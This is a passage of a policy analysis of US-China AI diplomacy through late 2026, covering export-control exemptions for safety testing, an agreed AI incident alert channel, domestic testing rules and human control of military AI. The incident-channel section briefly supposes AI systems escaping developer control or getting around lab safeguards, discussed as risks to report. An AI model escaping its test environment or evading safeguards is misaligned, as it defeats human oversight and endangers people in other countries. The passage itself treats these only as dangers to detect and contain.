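American officials have already made one exception to export controls for technical discussions with companies on the Entity List. After Huawei joined the list, American engineers began to avoid international meetings on mobile network standards, because a technical discussion with Huawei could need a license. Their absence gave Huawei more influence over the standards. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the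 exception to every organization on the list.

The exemption covers technology subject to few or no other controls, along with some encryption, but only for work meant to produce a published standard. An American company could use it to discuss with Z.ai how a standard should measure dangerous abilities, but probably not to run a private test with Z.ai if nobody plans to publish the methods.

No comparable exemption exists for AI safety testing, and neither the department nor Congress appears to have proposed one. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbors," legal protection for safety researchers and auditors who follow agreed practices. These would address an auditor's liability, but a listed company would still need a license to receive controlled information.

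The exemption would not be hard to write. The letter of June 26 dropped the license requirement for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees only two weeks after the original ban. A similar letter could name a few testers, including Chinese ones, and the material they may exchange. In computer security, export rules on hacking technology already make an exception for people who report software flaws or respond to attacks. But that exception does not override the Entity List, and an exemption for AI testing would have to override it explicitly to help Z.ai or the Beijing academy.

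What the exemption covers would be more contentious than how it is worded. Officials could defend sharing methods, definitions and total scores on the same grounds as standards work, so an exemption limited to these seems feasible. An exemption that covered a closed model's full answers or its weights would probably fail in Washington because of fears that the model could be copied.

Even the narrow version would protect only the American side. Employees of the Chinese institute would still need Chinese secrecy officials to assure them that discussing a failed test with foreigners was not a crime.

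## What the United States and China have accepted on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans called the talks candid and constructive, and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The talks did not get as far as testing or the legal protection that testers would need. The two governments announced no agreement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

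Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Each side made a promise about its own command system, but neither gained a way to check the other's. The promise required nothing new of the United States, which had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 nuclear policy. China had said less in public about its own practice, which makes its agreement somewhat more informative.

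### Two accounts of one summit

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start AI talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but American officials did not advertise the agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. A commentary from Fudan University in China, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), treated AI as one of the main subjects of the visit.

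On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover export controls on chips. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The ministry gave no details. The officials who run these talks mainly negotiate tariffs, so they would need specialists from elsewhere to discuss how to test a model.

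After Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and gives the date of the next exchange as "in November."

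The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." China left this off its list. Its Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, but kept using "artificial intelligence." The disagreement could matter in practice, because an official who reads "SI incident" might think only of the most advanced models, while "AI incident" could also cover a fault in a driverless car.

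The September agreement also left the design of the channel open. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. A week after both governments announced the channel, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the American plan as a proposal.

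### The speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

In his speech of November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange testing practices, which would go deeper than anything either government had officially mentioned before. But this was his expectation rather than an agreement between the governments, and China's September list mentions only an exchange of views. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

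Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control." The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

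VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but a Chinese official could later deny it without contradicting anything his government had published, which he could not do with the nuclear statement of 2024.

The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on December 14 and 15. A bilateral outcome on AI seems more likely there than a broad international statement. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reports that the American hosts have stripped down the G20's agenda. Trade may also crowd out AI, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Sky News Arabia, 2026).

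The table sorts the record up to the end of November 2026 by how much each side would have to show the other.

| Depth | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about one's own conduct | Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agreed, in both sides' written accounts |
| Promise about one's own conduct | Human involvement in major military actions, November 2026 | Announced by the United States; the Chinese account is vaguer |
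| Talk | Geneva, May 2024; AI dialogue, September 2026 | Carried out |
| Notification | Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026; no public sign that it is working |
| Exchange of methods | Practices for testing models before release | Expected by the United States; not on China's list |
| Shared tests | None | Not announced |
| Inspection | None | Not announced |

### What an incident channel needs

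The channel goes further than anything else both governments have put in writing on AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

A government can share only the incidents it knows about, so it first needs domestic companies to report them. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from state law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Fifteen days is far too long when a program is spreading from one network to another, and the state office would still have to pass the report to Washington.

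China has had stricter deadlines since November 2025, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general. Network operators must report serious incidents within hours. This should cover an AI system's attack on a power company. It probably would not cover a model that got around its safeguards in a laboratory without damaging any network, although the US government might want to know about that too.

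The two governments also need a threshold for sending an alert. They already share one for nuclear accidents. Both belong to a convention, adopted after Chernobyl, that requires a state to notify others if an accident releases radiation that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. An AI version could cover any system that has escaped its developer's control and could reach computers in the other country.

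The threshold they set will decide whether anyone pays attention to the alerts. Suppose American companies record 1,000 incidents a year, and five of them threaten China. If Washington forwards the 100 that look most serious, Beijing gets about two alerts a week, and at least 95 of the 100 don't involve a threat to China. If Washington forwards only ten, Chinese officials can take each one seriously, but Washington may have left out some of the five. Either government could also use a vague threshold as an excuse for withholding alerts.

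Open-weight models make this harder. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and attacks American hospitals with it, the Chinese developer may know nothing about it. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, "and they are dangerous" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If American officials make that complaint through the channel, their Chinese counterparts will probably treat it as a place for accusations and stop using it to admit their own problems.

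Finally, the sender has to withhold some details. An alert that explained how a model broke out of its test environment would teach the receiver how to do the same. To defend itself, the receiver only needs to know which systems are at risk, how to recognize the attack and how to block it. The two sides could agree on a short form with only these items. They could also promise not to publish an alert or use it to justify sanctions, though neither could enforce this.

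A well-designed channel is still useless if the other side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and China refused. Kelly and colleagues argue in the title of their analysis that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Washington and Moscow developed such a habit through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988 and mostly handled routine notices about missiles and inspections. An AI channel that carried a weekly test message or a monthly summary of minor incidents would at least show that someone was at the other end.

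### What Washington objects to

VOA reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

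Yet Trump said after the same trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," and he spoke at the White House of "joint guardrails." The statements are compatible if he will accept rules that he negotiates with Xi but not rules from an international body. That position would rule out a UN inspectorate for AI but allow an arrangement between the two governments.

The other American objection is the fear of losing the lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters. He said he would not accept regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." Asked how Washington could cooperate with a competitor, Bessent answered that "we must stay ahead." This fear gives Washington little reason to refuse an incident channel, which doesn't slow anyone down, or a discussion of testing methods, provided the methods don't help Chinese developers improve their models.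 It would be a much stronger reason to refuse a shared test that could delay the release of an American model.

### What Beijing objects to

China complains most persistently about chips. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and condemned technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The charge of exclusion has some basis in AI testing, since the international network of testing bodies does not include China.

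In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Centrum.cz reports that American officials were also looking at computing power that Chinese users rent through data centers abroad. Before the Miami summit, according to Sky News Arabia, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards for criticizing new Chinese regulations after years of imposing its own export controls and sanctions.

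The Americans kept chip controls out of the September talks, and China still agreed to the incident channel. Beijing therefore doesn't make relief from the controls a condition of every safety measure. It might still ask for relief in return for something more intrusive, such as letting Americans test an unpublished model.

China also prefers to govern AI through the United Nations. Asked in September whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be "the main channel" but was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China prefers the UN partly on principle and partly because it is convenient. It can expect support there from many developing countries, and the UN has no AI inspectors who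 might ask for access to Chinese laboratories.

Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared losing its advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If the Chinese government shares this view, it has reason to wait for better terms.

After the leaders agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity," Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined reciprocity as equality in sovereignty, with neither country standing above the other. His remarks appear in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the *Los Angeles Times*. Under this definition, China could accept tests that both sides run on equal terms, but not American inspections of Chinese companies unless Chinese inspectors could also visit American ones. In the 1990s, the same demand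 for equal treatment helped the Russian military keep its biological laboratories closed.

### What each has at home

A state might need less access to a rival's systems if it could rely on what the rival's own authorities and auditors find. China has more binding rules than the United States, which has gone further in proposing to give outsiders access.

Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public must register it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment if it could influence public opinion. A technical standard for the assessment calls for at least 2,000 test questions and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard deals mostly with political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The government's AI safety framework, now in version 3.0, covers more of the risks that concern the US government, but it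 is voluntary.

In the United States, six companies signed an accord with Trump on September 29, 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It has no legal force. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

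| | China's filing rules | China's Framework 3.0 | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | No | No | No, a promise by two companies |
| Who checks? | The companies and the regulator | The companies | An outside auditor | Outsiders working inside the company |
| Main subject | Harmful or forbidden content | A wide range of risks, including deception | The company's internal controls | The company's most advanced work |
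| What could a rival rely on? | That a service went through the process | What officials consider dangerous | Little until auditors publish something | Reports, if the evaluators may share them |

A Chinese company that lies to its regulator risks a penalty, so the registration is good evidence that some testing took place. But American officials don't see the results, and would learn little from them about whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The Chinese government could also excuse a company that works for the army, and nobody outside would know.

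The American promises have little legal force, though they may have slightly more than they appear to, because regulators can sue a company that deceives its customers about its public promises. Embedded evaluators would be the most useful to a rival, since people who work in a company for months can notice things that the company would leave out of a report. But Beijing would have to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and working under American law, to report a danger that Washington preferred to hide. Evaluators from a neutral country would be more credible, but the June order that cut foreign staff off from Anthropic's models shows how easily Washington could remove them.

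### Human control of weapons

The November understanding on military decisions is broader than the nuclear one and much less precise. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander is sufficiently involved if he approves a whole operation, or whether he has to confirm each strike. Existing Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Bessent's words go further than that policy if they apply to "any military decisions," but they may require nothing new if they apply only to major operations.

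The U.S. and Chinese armed forces are both moving toward faster automated systems. U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He supports the understanding because commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

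*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Monitoring would be very difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer considered a target or just approved the computer's recommendation. An inspector would have to read the software and watch the staff at work, which would reveal how the army plans to fight.

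The two countries have also had the chance to accept international texts at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of these texts is binding or provides for inspections.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
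| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | A declaration with 20 principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The first text was a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, then agreed to much the same principle with Biden in Lima two months later. China therefore probably objected in Seoul to other parts of the text, or to a process that the United States and its allies had shaped, rather than to human control of nuclear weapons.

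The American position changed with the administration. The United States refused to endorse the declaration at A Coruña, although it asked for little more than clear human responsibility, testing, training and some sharing of information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed it, according to Reuters. Trump's dislike of international rules may explain the refusal. But nine months later his Treasury secretary announced a stronger-sounding commitment after a private meeting with Xi.

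China has meanwhile continued to pursue international cooperation on AI on its own terms. In November 2026 it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands, which had hosted the first REAIM summit. The two governments supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). They also agreed to keep discussing export controls, which matter to Beijing because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need.
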